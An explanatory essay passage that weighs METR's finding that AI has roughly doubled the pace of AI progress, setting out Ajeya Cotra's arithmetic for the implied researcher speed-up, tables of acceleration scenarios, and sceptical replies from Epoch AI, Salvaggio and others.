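In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra draws the most dramatic conclusion from METR's assessment. She argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. If the acceleration compounds, she says, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the removed evidence.

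The argument starts from the fact that researchers improve only the software. Progress also comes from larger training runs. If software efficiency grows at a rate *s* and training compute at a rate *c*, overall progress goes at *s* + *c*. To make that *m* times as fast while compute grows as before, software has to improve

*m* + (*m* − 1) × *c*/*s*

times as fast as it did. Cotra estimates that a doubling of overall progress needs software progress to be 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which corresponds to compute contributing between half as much as software and the same amount.

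Researchers also need experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so that research effort is proportional to the square root of each. Without extra compute, the speed-up in labour then has to be the square of the speed-up in software. Applying these assumptions to METR's range of estimates gives very different answers:

| Speed-up in overall progress | Needed in software | Needed in research labour |
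|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times (all developers included) | 1.6 to 1.8 times | 2.6 to 3.2 times |
| 1.5 times (low end of the interval) | 1.8 to 2.0 times | 3.1 to 4.0 times |
| 1.9 times (central estimate) | 2.4 to 2.8 times | 5.5 to 7.8 times |
| 2.8 times (high end of the interval) | 3.7 to 4.6 times | 14 to 21 times |

Cotra settles on an estimate of 4 to 9 times, allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to sustain the new pace. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to about 10 times, as if every researcher had ten days for each calendar day. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their gain from internal models at about 12 times.

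That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the calculated range is so wide that many survey results would have fitted it. The square also depends on how easily labour can replace experiments. If σ is 0.5, as in the earlier example, a thousand times as much labour could not quite double research effort on fixed compute, so AI labour alone could not have produced the speed-up Cotra infers. If METR is right about the cause, either compute limits research less than in that example, or Anthropic also greatly increased its compute for experiments.

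Cotra's forecast depends on the acceleration continuing to build. A simple calculation, much cruder than a proper model, shows how much turns on this. Call the progress that Anthropic used to make in a year an "old year". Over the past year it made about two of them. Suppose that every further two old years of progress raises the speed by some fixed percentage:

| Increase in speed per two old years of progress | Time for the next two old years | Time for an endless series |
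|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 6 months | 1 year |
| 50 per cent | 8 months | 2 years |
| 20 per cent | 10 months | 5 years |
| None | 12 months | Never finishes |

In the top row, progress becomes runaway within a year. In the bottom row, AI has doubled the pace of progress once, and the pace stays at that level. METR's data consist mainly of one average speed before October 2025 and one after it, which isn't enough to distinguish the two cases. Further acceleration would also have to overcome the minimum time that each training run takes.

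Sceptics can therefore accept every number METR published. Epoch AI's April analysis gives them some support. Two straight lines, a steeper one for reasoning models and a shallower one for the rest, fit the three accelerating measures best, although several accelerating curves fit almost as well. Salvaggio argues that the measured gains come mostly from training on tasks with verifiable answers, and that a model can improve greatly at those tasks without gaining the other abilities it would need to improve itself. He also doubts that many copies of one model can supply the variety that research needs.

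Salvaggio's objection is strongest against the claim that AI will soon run the whole process. It is weaker against the claim that AI already speeds the process up, because writing and testing code are a large part of AI research and have verifiable answers. The sceptics also cannot claim that events have gone as they expected. A doubling mostly due to AI would count against Chollet's forecast of roughly linear progress. Even researchers who take the risk seriously were surprised. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

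METR's findings do not yet amount to an intelligence explosion, which would require each round of gains to come faster without more people or hardware. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but agents also need chips to run, and the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents, measured at list prices, roughly quadrupled in the two months to October. Self-reported gains of 12 times would meet the condition Cunningham and colleagues set for the models of mid-2026, but those gains come from later models, which must meet a higher threshold. The feedback loop may therefore have grown much stronger than Naam's estimate implies and still not sustain itself.

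The next few measurements should separate the two readings. If the speed doubles each time models make as much progress as used to take two years, Anthropic's models will make as much progress between October 2026 and April 2027 as they did in the whole previous year, and as much again by July. If the speed-up was a single step, they will need until October 2027 to match the previous year's progress. Benchmarks may not be good enough to show the difference soon enough. METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning the best models already score close to the maximum. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.
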